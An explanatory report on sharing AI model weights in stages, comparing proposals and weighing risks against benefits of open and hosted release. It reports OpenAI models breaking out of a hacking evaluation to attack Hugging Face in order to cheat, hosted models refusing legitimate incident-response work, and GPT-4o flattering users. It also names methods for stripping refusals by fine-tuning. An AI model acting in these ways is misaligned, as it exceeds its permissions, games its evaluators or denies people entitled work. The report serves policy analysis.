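# Sharing AI model weights in stages with regulators, researchers and product developers instead of releasing them to everyone

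## What model weights are and the ways to share them

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it has learned in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. The developer of a capable model can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet. Staged disclosure is an option between these two, in which the developer gives the weights to chosen groups first and to wider groups only when certain conditions hold. The groups are safety researchers, public authorities that oversee or test AI models, and companies that build products on a model someone else made.

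Publishing the weights is called public release, or open-weight release. People often call the result "open source", but this is usually wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

### The file and what it takes to run it

A language model calculates an output from an input, such as a question, and its weights are the fixed values in that calculation. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes them in its 2024 report on open-weight models as numerical values that a model learns from many examples. After training, the weights are stored in a file that can be copied like any other.

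Anyone who has the weights still needs a machine with enough memory to load them, and the memory required depends on the number of weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published, has 405 billion. They fill 810 gigabytes at their original 16 bits each, or 405 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that the 8-bit version needs at least eight Nvidia H100s and the 16-bit version eleven, or twelve for texts of the maximum length. An H100, a processor common in AI data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000, so the total starts at roughly $200,000 for the 8-bit version and $300,000 for the 16-bit version, before servers and electricity. Retraining the whole model takes far more memory, 3.25 terabytes. Users can also rent the machines from a cloud company, and the smallest models run on a personal computer.

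Published models have grown since. The US company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026. It has 975 billion weights but uses only about 41 billion of them at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). This design reduces calculation more than storage. By the same arithmetic as for Llama, Inkling would take up 975 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and need thirteen H100s to hold it. Few individuals can pay for that, but a company or a government can.

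### Fine-tuning, safeguards and why publication is final

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change its behaviour. A law firm might use it to improve a model's contract drafting. It takes far less data, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, which makes it important both to people who want to build on a model and to people who want to remove its safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

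Filters and monitoring are separate programs that run beside the model on the developer's servers, so someone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, so every copy includes the refusals, but fine-tuning can undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how one skilled team can remove a model's safety training and pass the altered copy on to people who could not have done it themselves.

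A developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it, limit the number of requests, close an account, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain write that the developer loses each of these powers "with respect to that copy" once somebody downloads the weights.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and reports over three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month.

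Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers. The largest models may also be easier to control, since they tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive legal demands. But a takedown does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, and a file can spread without a central host. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other. A developer can also publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it. Most of the argument for caution about publication starts from the fact that a developer can publish private weights later but cannot make published weights private again.

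### Forms of access, from a chat window to a public file

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from a model that outsiders cannot use at all to one that comes with its data and code and no restrictions on use. The list has no level between a hosted fine-tuning service and weights that anyone can download, which is where the arrangements that matter most to staged disclosure fall. The table below includes these arrangements and is ordered by how much the developer hands over.

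| Form of access | What the recipient can do | What the developer can still monitor, change or revoke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted access | Send inputs and receive outputs, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Nearly everything: it can log use, filter inputs and outputs, replace the model and close accounts |
| Fine-tuning API | Also retrain the model on new data, without receiving the weights | The same, and it can screen the training data; the retrained model stays on its servers |
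| Remote white-box access | Also read and alter the model's internal values while it runs on the developer's machines | It can log operations, limit which ones the interface allows and end the access |
| Weights sealed on the recipient's premises | Run all or part of the model on local hardware, without a complete, readable copy of the weights | It can withhold whatever the model needs in order to run: a key, an approved chip or the missing layers |
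| Controlled download | Run, inspect, retrain and copy the model without the developer's help | It knows who received the file and can enforce a contract; it cannot see the use or recall the copy |
| Public release | The same, for anyone | Almost nothing: it can enforce licence terms where it finds a breach, and decide about its next model |

A fine-tuning API can let customers train a model on their own data, using a training procedure they write themselves, while the weights stay with the host. Thinking Machines sells one called Tinker, and in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* it argues that this kind of access captures most of the benefits of openness. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but it also concedes that such a service allows worse misuse than an ordinary API does. Researchers have used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to remove GPT-4's protections without having its weights.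 The host still has a chance to notice such an attempt and cut the customer off.

White-box access is the ability to read and alter a model's internal values, either on one's own copy or remotely. With remote access, the researcher sends instructions to the developer's machines, which carry them out and return the results. The usefulness of remote access depends on which operations the developer has thought to allow.

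Sealed weights are the least mature of the six. Casper and colleagues discuss several techniques that might serve as a step before publication, and are doubtful about all of them:

- Split deployment puts some of the model's layers on the recipient's machine and leaves the rest on the developer's server. The two have to exchange data for every piece of text the model produces, which slows it down. An attacker can also reconstruct a small hidden portion fairly easily, and nobody yet knows how much of a large model the developer would have to hide to prevent this.
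- Hardware locking ties the model to particular secure chips. It calls for specialised equipment that poorer recipients may be unable to afford.
- Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stays encrypted throughout. The developer could hand over an encrypted model and remain the only party able to prepare inputs for it. Existing systems cope with models of tens of millions of weights, around ten thousand times smaller than Inkling.

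The developer loses the most control in moving from sealed weights to a controlled download. An approved laboratory with a readable copy can technically do everything that a member of the public can do with a published model. Unlike with public release, however, few people hold the file, the developer knows who they are, and it can use a contract to penalize a recipient who passes the file on. The developer can also hide a different pattern in the weights of each recipient's copy to trace leaks, although a determined holder may be able to remove it.

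The table does not rank the forms of access by usefulness or danger. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, warn that calling access a "spectrum" suggests that what people can do with a model grows in step with what they receive, and the evidence for that is thin. A user with one form of access can also sometimes extract information that belongs to another.

### Two meanings of "staged release"

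In 2019, "staged release" meant releasing versions of a model one at a time, each to everyone. OpenAI published the weights of smaller versions of GPT-2, an early language model, while it held back the full version over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

The phrase now usually means giving access to a model to one group of people after another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as "releasing models to progressively larger groups". This description doesn't specify what the groups receive, which is very often only hosted access. In Project Glasswing, for instance, Anthropic kept the weights of its model Claude Mythos Preview but let a small set of trusted organisations query it early, so that they could prepare their defences before it reached the public.

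Staged disclosure of weights means that, at some point, a chosen group has the weights and the public does not. It is narrower than widening access to a model in stages, which may never include such a point even if the weights are eventually published. Thinking Machines proposes to begin with hosted access for a limited population, widen to monitored access for the public and eventually open the weights. It also offers white-box access to vetted researchers, but does not specify whether this includes a copy of the weights. If it does not, the weights would pass from one holder to everyone in a single step. The Chinese developer Z.ai followed a similar order with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, vetted security partners evaluated the model in "controlled settings", then came broader access and an API, and the full weights followed once safety evaluations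 were complete. It is unclear from this account whether the partners ever had a copy of the weights.

Kembery and colleagues divide any decision about access into who gets it, which parts of the model it covers (weights, code, training data) and what those people may do with them, such as sampling outputs, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying. A developer can therefore widen access in stages by giving the same access to more people or deeper access to the same people. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested that developers deepen access in stages, starting with research papers and the outline of the architecture, then offering an API or a trial site, and finally releasing the weights.

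Access can also widen by date alone. When Thinking Machines published Inkling, it held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until testing was finished (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). Those weights have since been released. It is unclear how long such a delay should last. NTIA says the purpose is to allow time for safety research and for risks to emerge, and quotes an estimate that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Thinking Machines worries that stages may move too slowly for the lessons to remain relevant to the next generation of models.

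Recipients need different depths of access. Safety researchers study how models work and fail, and some of their experiments require internal values that an ordinary API does not expose. Supervisory authorities, the public bodies that oversee or test AI models, such as the EU AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute, need to know the worst that a model could do. One way to find out is adversarial fine-tuning, which means retraining a model to remove its refusals so that evaluators can measure what a malicious user could do with it. Downstream developers, the companies and individuals who build products on other people's models, want to fine-tune models on their own confidential data and run the result on infrastructure they control.

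### Marginal risk

Any decision to widen access needs a baseline, which is what existing models and tools already make possible. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to that baseline. For example, if a published model of equal ability will already answer a dangerous question, releasing a second such model adds little risk.

Under NTIA's test, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater when the weights are widely available than when a comparable model stays closed. It must exceed the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less capable AI models. It must also come from future releases, beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public, since no policy can recall those weights. The agency adds that having one unsafe model in circulation does not make it wise to distribute another.

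Thinking Machines applied a version of this reasoning to its model Inkling. It fine-tuned variants of the model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The variants provided no new help beyond what existing open-weight models offered, and the company released Inkling. Most of this account comes from the company itself, but four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release and reported no meaningful increase in risk.

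Users of the method acknowledge that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small, individually acceptable steps can add up to a large increase in total risk. The evidence also tends to come late, because most research on what capable models can do uses models that are already out and reveals little about the one a developer is about to release. As NTIA observes, the finding that would have justified a restriction may arrive only after the weights are public.

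## The case for sharing weights in stages

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, and evidence of the model's dangers often comes late. Supporters of staging argue that if a few groups use the model first, while the developer can still withdraw access, some of that evidence will arrive in time to change the decision about whether to publish. Early access also gives those groups time to prepare. When a developer publishes without warning, people who protect computer networks get the weights on the same day as people who attack them.

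Many people who argue for sharing weights in stages want them to be public eventually. Thinking Machines, which publishes weights, argues that the people who do a job know best what an AI model should do in that job, and should be able to shape the model directly. It says that every model reflects the assumptions of whoever trained it, that open weights let outsiders inspect and revise those assumptions, and that without strong open models, expertise could become concentrated in a few laboratories.

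Thinking Machines' main example of the danger is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Defenders could use such a model to find and patch flaws, but attackers could use it against everyone who had not yet patched. Thinking Machines does not claim to know which effect would be larger. It concludes that indiscriminate publication is unsafe, and proposes sharing weights in stages as a way to eventually publish them.

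### Whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it

Thinking Machines divides the decision into two questions, one of which is whether the model is safe. The developer answers this by testing which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people could get hold of it, and what happens once somebody removes the safeguards. The company ran such tests on Inkling before publishing it. It would also like to make models safer by leaving dangerous specialist knowledge out of the training data, but it treats this as an open research problem.

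The other question is whether the "ecosystem" of organisations and tools that would have to cope with misuse is ready. Readiness includes individual organisations patching their systems early or catching attacks in progress, and researchers building tools that use AI models to strengthen defences on a large scale.

Because safety depends on the ecosystem as well as the model, waiting can help even if it produces no new test results. A model that is too risky to publish today may be acceptable in a year with the same weights, because hospitals, banks and software companies will have had time to fix weaknesses it could have exploited.

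The company acknowledges that defenders learn to cope with a capable model by working with it, but that each expansion of access also adds people who could misuse it. Staging is meant to give access first to the people most likely to use it for protection.

### What each stage is for

Early hosted access lets defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems and repair them. Thinking Machines compares this to responsible disclosure in software security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and allows time for a patch before telling the public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed that pattern with Mythos Preview. The comparison works less well outside software, because nobody can issue a patch against a dangerous biological recipe. Even within software, a model may find flaws in systems whose owners were not offered early access.

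Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model to build tools that detect and block attacks. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Thinking Machines also cites gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that OpenAI made by fine-tuning gpt-oss to sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI had the gpt-oss weights from the start, so this example is stronger evidence for fine-tuning as a method of defence than for giving outsiders early access.

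White-box access lets vetted safety researchers study how a model fails, which Thinking Machines likens to crash-testing cars. The company says researchers needed open weights to discover that optimised text can bypass a model's refusals, that deleting a single direction in the model's internal values can remove them, and that they are concentrated in the first few words of a reply. This is good evidence for deep access, but weaker evidence for deep access restricted to a vetted group. These researchers worked on models that anyone could examine, and a small group might have missed what a large, unselected one found.

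Finally, the public would get monitored access before the weights were released. The developer could then see how people try to misuse the model while it can still stop them, and warn others what to expect once the controls are gone.

The company's rule at every step is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and to use what it learns from each release to plan the next. Publication is not automatic, so a model could stay at monitored access indefinitely.

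Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet set the conditions for moving from one stage to the next, including what evidence would justify a step, how much uncertainty to tolerate, which changes in a model's capability or accessibility should halt progress, and how to measure the readiness of the ecosystem. It promises a fuller framework with access criteria and stop conditions. Until then, the rule constrains very little, because a developer can call the evidence sufficient if it wants to publish or ask for more if it doesn't, and an outsider could not show that it had broken the rule.

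### Staging as the treatment for a middle zone

A Chinese framework published in November 2026 gives staging a more definite place. Its sponsors are Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and the developer Z.ai. Tse and colleagues, who wrote it, sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after mitigation:

- In the green zone the risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that someone has stripped of their safeguards. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm.
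- In the yellow zone the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The developer uses restricted or staged release. It can widen access gradually, admit vetted researchers and auditors, open the model for particular uses, or host it while considering publication.
- In the red zone the model has crossed a line fixed in advance for a field such as cyberattack or biological weapons. The developer suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again.

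The yellow zone offers the most precise argument for staging in any of these proposals. A company that hosts a medium-risk model can keep the risk tolerable by checking who its users are, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy the model. It loses all these safeguards if it publishes the weights. Restricted or staged release keeps them in place while the company looks for reasons to move the model to the green zone.

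Tse and colleagues estimate risk from four factors: the setting in which people will run the model, the people who might cause harm with it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want an overall judgement rather than a separate pass mark for each factor.

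They also set a lower threshold for published weights than for a hosted model of the same ability. An evaluator can judge a hosted model with its filters and refusals in place, but has to judge published weights by the most that a well-funded team could get out of them through fine-tuning. A host can also turn some customers away, while publication gives access to everyone, from casual users and skilled programmers to professional teams and groups with as many resources as the developer. Staging restores some of the ability to choose who gets access.

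Like Thinking Machines, Tse and colleagues accept that a model can become safer to release as society becomes more resilient, and they also offer no scale for measuring that resilience. They are more specific about when to repeat the tests, calling for new ones after any material change to the training data, the later training, the architecture, the model's use of tools or the manner of release. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for a model that surpasses the best closed models, and only light measures for one far below them. Their framework does not cover a model escaping human control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this more likely than hosting does.

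DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, ties its release policy even more closely to how a model ranks against others, according to *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the best existing open-weight model. If the model equals or beats that one but falls short of the global frontier, DeepSeek must first test it without its guardrails and must consider releasing it in stages. DeepSeek may not publish a model at or beyond the frontier unless it can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin of safety.

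These levels are easier to apply than a judgement about society's resilience, since anyone can compare benchmark scores. But a model's level depends on what competitors release. When a rival publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model in the middle level drops to the lowest one, and the duty to consider staging ends even though nobody is better prepared.

### Outside standards and permanent tiers

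The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published an earlier proposal in July 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects instead that each developer judges its own releases and that no common standard exists. Anthropic had warned of a potentially high risk that its closed model Claude Opus 4 could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published an update of its model R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks. The paper concedes that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest.

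OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss in 2025 is a more telling example. The company delayed the model for further testing, fine-tuned it for malicious tasks, decided that it was no more dangerous than existing models, and published it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those companies may also have found their models safe, but outsiders had to take their word for it.

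Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to lead in setting the thresholds and test methods, together with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Formal international standards would be better in principle but take too long to agree on. They suggest that the institutes build on the safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a system's safety to the evidence for each. Most models could stay open. For a frontier model that exceeds the thresholds but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it.

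Petropoulos and colleagues cite as precedents dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved scientists access to genetic and health data under security conditions. Other researchers would work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can experiment with the model without receiving its weights. Developers would have to pay for the vetting, monitoring and infrastructure. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that applying the medical approach to AI would take "careful new design".

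This proposal is the closest of the three to staged disclosure of weights in the strict sense. Tse and colleagues include controlled download among the options for a yellow model, but do not make it the usual one. The stages at Thinking Machines consist mainly of hosted use and hosted fine-tuning, and the company's argument does not require giving any outside laboratory a copy of the weights.

The proposals also differ on where the stages lead. Thinking Machines sees them as a path towards openness that may stop before full release. In the Chinese framework, a yellow model is pending a new evaluation. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never leave the restricted tier, leaving most of the world without access to them, and regard this as a natural result of managing risk properly.

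### Who can require a developer to wait

Thinking Machines makes every decision about staging itself. So does a developer that adopts the Chinese framework, although the framework's zones narrow the choices. Özcan and colleagues would subject these decisions to standards written by others, which would be voluntary at first and perhaps binding later. Toh and Jain go furthest, proposing that regulators assign models to tiers and decide who may use each, and that an independent evaluator certify the assignments. The public could never download the weights of models in the top tier. Toh and Jain distinguish this from staged release because it classifies users by purpose instead of making the public wait for access.

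In 2024, the US government considered requiring staged release. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of the agency's report on open weights, lists mandatory staged release as one possible restriction, along with export controls, licences for companies that receive weights, and official review of a model's licence before release. The report's other two options were to monitor the field while building the capacity to respond, and to accept or actively promote openness.

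One commenter, Anthony Barrett, had advised developers to hold back downloadable weights until a secured or structured release had run long enough without substantial harm. NTIA said that requiring this could make advanced models harder to examine, slow safety research, and drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. If those countries kept publishing weights, the risks would remain. The agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended monitoring.

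Voluntary staging avoids the drawbacks of compulsion, but it binds only the developers who choose it. If a careful company holds a model back for three months and a careless one publishes an equivalent in the meantime, the delay protects people only until then.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes a way to make the bargain attractive to companies. American laboratories that want an exemption from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against security threats, would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. This also addresses the suspicion that staged release will be delayed indefinitely, because it gives laboratories clear tests to pass and tells the public when to expect the weights.

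### What waiting costs and what it saves

A stage is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefit people lose by waiting.

Suppose that publishing a model would bring 1 unit of benefit a month, and that giving only chosen groups access for the first two months would preserve half of that benefit. Waiting to publish then loses 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 unit of benefit. Suppose also that the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, that publishing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and that the two-month stage has a 50% chance of revealing the danger, in which case the developer withholds the weights. On average, waiting prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 units of harm, which is 1.5 units more than the benefit lost.

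The table changes one or two of the numbers at a time. All of them are invented.

| Case | Average harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net result of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case above | 2.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Similar models are already public, so release would add only 20 units of harm | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| The same, but the stage keeps 90% of the benefit | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Harm is 100 again and the stage keeps half the benefit, but it reveals the danger only one time in ten | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

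When similar models are already public, even a stage that always revealed the danger would prevent only 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit of harm, which equals the loss from waiting. With the other numbers unchanged, the added harm has to exceed 40 units before waiting prevents more harm than it causes. Staging therefore makes much more sense for a model that can do something no public model can than for one that is catching up. People disagree about how to measure the added harm, but DeepSeek's levels and the graded scrutiny in the Chinese framework both follow this pattern.

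The result also depends on how much of the benefit is still available while access is restricted. If hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of open weights, as Thinking Machines claims, waiting loses little and can be worthwhile even for a model that adds little danger. Waiting loses far more if it shuts out the users who would have gained most, such as a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server.

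The same arithmetic suggests a limit to the delay. Suppose each additional two-month stage reveals half of the dangers still hidden. A second stage would then prevent another 1.25 units of harm for a loss of about 1, which is just worthwhile. A third would prevent only about 0.6, less than the loss from waiting. The developer should therefore publish after four months, unless a reason not to has turned up.

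These results depend on several assumptions, and nobody has measured the quantities in them for a real model. The calculation assumes that the developer acts on what it finds. If commercial pressure leads the developer to publish regardless, the stage loses 1 unit of benefit and prevents no harm. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If the developer withheld 5% of harmless models by mistake, and each would have brought 24 more months of benefit, the average loss would be 0.95 × 0.05 × 24, or about 1.1 units, which would erase most of the gain in the first case.

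The calculation leaves out one benefit of waiting, the preparation that Thinking Machines emphasises. Preparation reduces harm even when the danger goes unnoticed during the stage and the developer publishes the weights. If defenders used the two months to cut that remaining harm by a fifth, they would prevent another 0.5 units of harm in the first case.

The figures are also based on the assumption that nobody leaks the weights during the stage and no rival publishes an equal model before it ends. A leak would cause the harm sooner without giving the public the benefit of an open release. If a rival published an equal model, the second row of the table would apply instead of the first while the developer was still waiting.

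## The cases for full public release and for keeping weights with the developer

Whether staged release is worthwhile depends on how much benefit and harm would come from making a model's weights public. Supporters of full public release expect large benefits and little added harm, so they see staging mainly as a delay. Supporters of keeping weights on the developer's servers worry more about the harm and think hosted access can provide most of the benefits. They see giving the weights to even a few outsiders as an unnecessary risk.

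### Scrutiny, competition and control

When weights are public, anyone can examine a model without asking its developer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that outside scrutiny of earlier digital technologies, including by members of the groups those technologies harmed most, revealed problems that developers had missed. A developer that picks its own examiners can choose experts in the dangers it already worries about, but it can't know whom to choose to find the dangers it hasn't considered.

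Researchers who download a model's weights can also keep using the same version. Companies that host models regularly retire them, and outsiders can then no longer repeat experiments on them. The companies' filters also obstruct some legitimate research, such as studies that use a model to simulate how people behave, including toxic speech. But weights alone are not enough for some research, such as tracing how a model acquired a bias, which also requires the training data.

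The main economic argument for full release is competition. Only the developer and its partners can sell access to a hosted model, whereas any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese open models are cheap partly because rival hosts push the price towards the cost of computing. Kapoor and colleagues expect little effect further up the supply chain, where a few companies make the chips. Nvidia, the largest of those companies, is a leading advocate of open weights and has an interest in them because they widen demand for its chips beyond a handful of big AI developers, according to Head Topics' *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*.

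Kapoor and colleagues, who are sympathetic to openness, called the size of these economic benefits "largely undocumented". For example, customers might choose a model for its quality and care little whether it is open.

Public weights also let customers choose who handles their data. Airbnb uses some Chinese models, but says it runs them only through approved American providers that keep its data separate, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. This lets it use a model without sending data to the company that made it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, for regulated work and for authorised security testing.

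### Hugging Face and the models that refused

Open weights helped Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models for download, defend itself during an attack in July 2026. An autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of its infrastructure through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its team used AI models to reconstruct the attackers' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading hosted models, sending them large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days,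 and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. The hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Fortune (2026).

The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI said the models had gained internet access during an evaluation of their hacking ability and had broken into Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat. No outsider held these models' weights, so keeping weights private did not prevent the attack. However, it did let OpenAI see what its models were doing, and its security team noticed the activity independently.

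The case is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they control, and Hugging Face advises others to have one tested and ready before an incident. The case gives less support for publishing the most capable weights, because GLM-5.2, which was already public, was good enough. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could have relaxed its filters for a security team it knew, but the credentials would still have gone to an outside server. Staged disclosure would have avoided both the filters and the outside server, but only if Hugging Face had received the weights before the attack.

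### The July letter

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to matching the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. The letter had 25 signatories on its first day (Fortune, 2026), and 77 organisations had signed within three days (PPC Land). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which all sell access to closed models.

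The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent teams will find and fix more weaknesses than one company can. They add that closed models can also be broken into and can fail in ways outsiders do not see. If a country relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

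Much of the case for full release rests on a comparison with open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which now supports most of the internet. The comparison holds for accidental flaws, because users of a program want the repaired version. But someone who downloaded a model to write malware has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses, so the comparison fails for misuse.

The letter contains no measurements of risk or benefit. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms". It does not mention staged disclosure. A developer could sign it and still choose to release its own weights in stages.

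### The argument from marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues give the most careful defence of the demand for demonstrated harm. Their paper sets out a procedure for finding the marginal risk of an open model. An analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then establishes how much of that risk exists without open models and how society already defends against it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

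A language model can write a convincing phishing email, but spam filters and operating systems catch such emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. A study that shows only that a model can write one therefore does not show that more people will lose money.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, including phishing, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found six incomplete and said that, on their own, these studies did not show that open models had increased the danger to society, though they stressed that this did not make the studies wrong.

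They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools, nobody had shown that criminals were using open models for this, and defenders had better access to their own systems. They considered the risk considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent, because users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, some of the models could run on a phone, and good defences were hard to imagine.

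The first result, from 2024, depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Claude Mythos Preview's success at finding vulnerabilities has put that assumption in doubt. Mythos is a closed model, so its success does not show that open models have caused comparable harm, but nobody can rely on that result any longer when deciding whether to publish a model of similar ability.

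The estimated harm from publishing weights can also change with the baseline. As an invented example, suppose criminals now carry out 100 successful attacks a year. With a new model, they would carry out 110 if the developer hosted it, 112 if it also gave the weights to a vetted group, and 130 if it published them. Publication adds 30 attacks compared with today and 18 compared with staged release. A developer choosing between staged release and publication needs the second figure, which a study comparing an open model with a web search does not measure. Kapoor and colleagues say that analysts can compare open release with restricted release, but that they must also count failures of the restricted model's safeguards.

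Their procedure does not determine whether to publish a model. It does not weigh the risks against the benefits or consider what is lost by withholding it, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. When the evidence is poor, the decision therefore depends on which side bears the burden of proof. Supporters of public release want proof of harm before anyone restricts a model, while supporters of hosting want proof of safety before anyone publishes one, because publication is permanent.

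### Staging as a gate run by incumbents

Supporters of public release suspect that restrictions will protect established companies. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and that they wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Mishcon de Reya argues more mildly that restricting access may favour large AI companies while failing to stop sophisticated attackers.

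Neither was discussing staged disclosure, but the objection applies to it. If the developer decides who receives the weights first, a start-up that hopes to compete with it will not expect to get them early. Giving the decision to a public body raises a different worry. Sacks called a proposed testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same rules, according to Fortune (2026). Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds a concern about liberty, because a government that controls which models people may use can more easily interfere with access to information.

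The objection is stronger if the developer would otherwise have published the weights, because staging then denies them to everyone who is not chosen. If the developer would otherwise have kept the weights on its own servers, staging gives some outsiders more access and takes nothing from the public.

### Structured access

Supporters of hosting still want people outside the developer to be able to use AI models. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how developers can let people use a model at arm's length, without distributing it, to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving safe ones available. The developer has to restrict how people use the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Anyone who holds the weights can modify the model freely, so a developer that hands them over can no longer prevent modification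 and loses most of its control over how the model is used.

OpenAI had already kept model weights private with GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI (2024) explained the decision in a comment to NTIA, which was then studying open weights. The company wanted revenue to pay for its research. It also found it hard to predict what people would do with the model, and felt safer offering a service whose terms it could change. The decision had both commercial and safety reasons from the start, which is one reason critics are skeptical of the safety argument.

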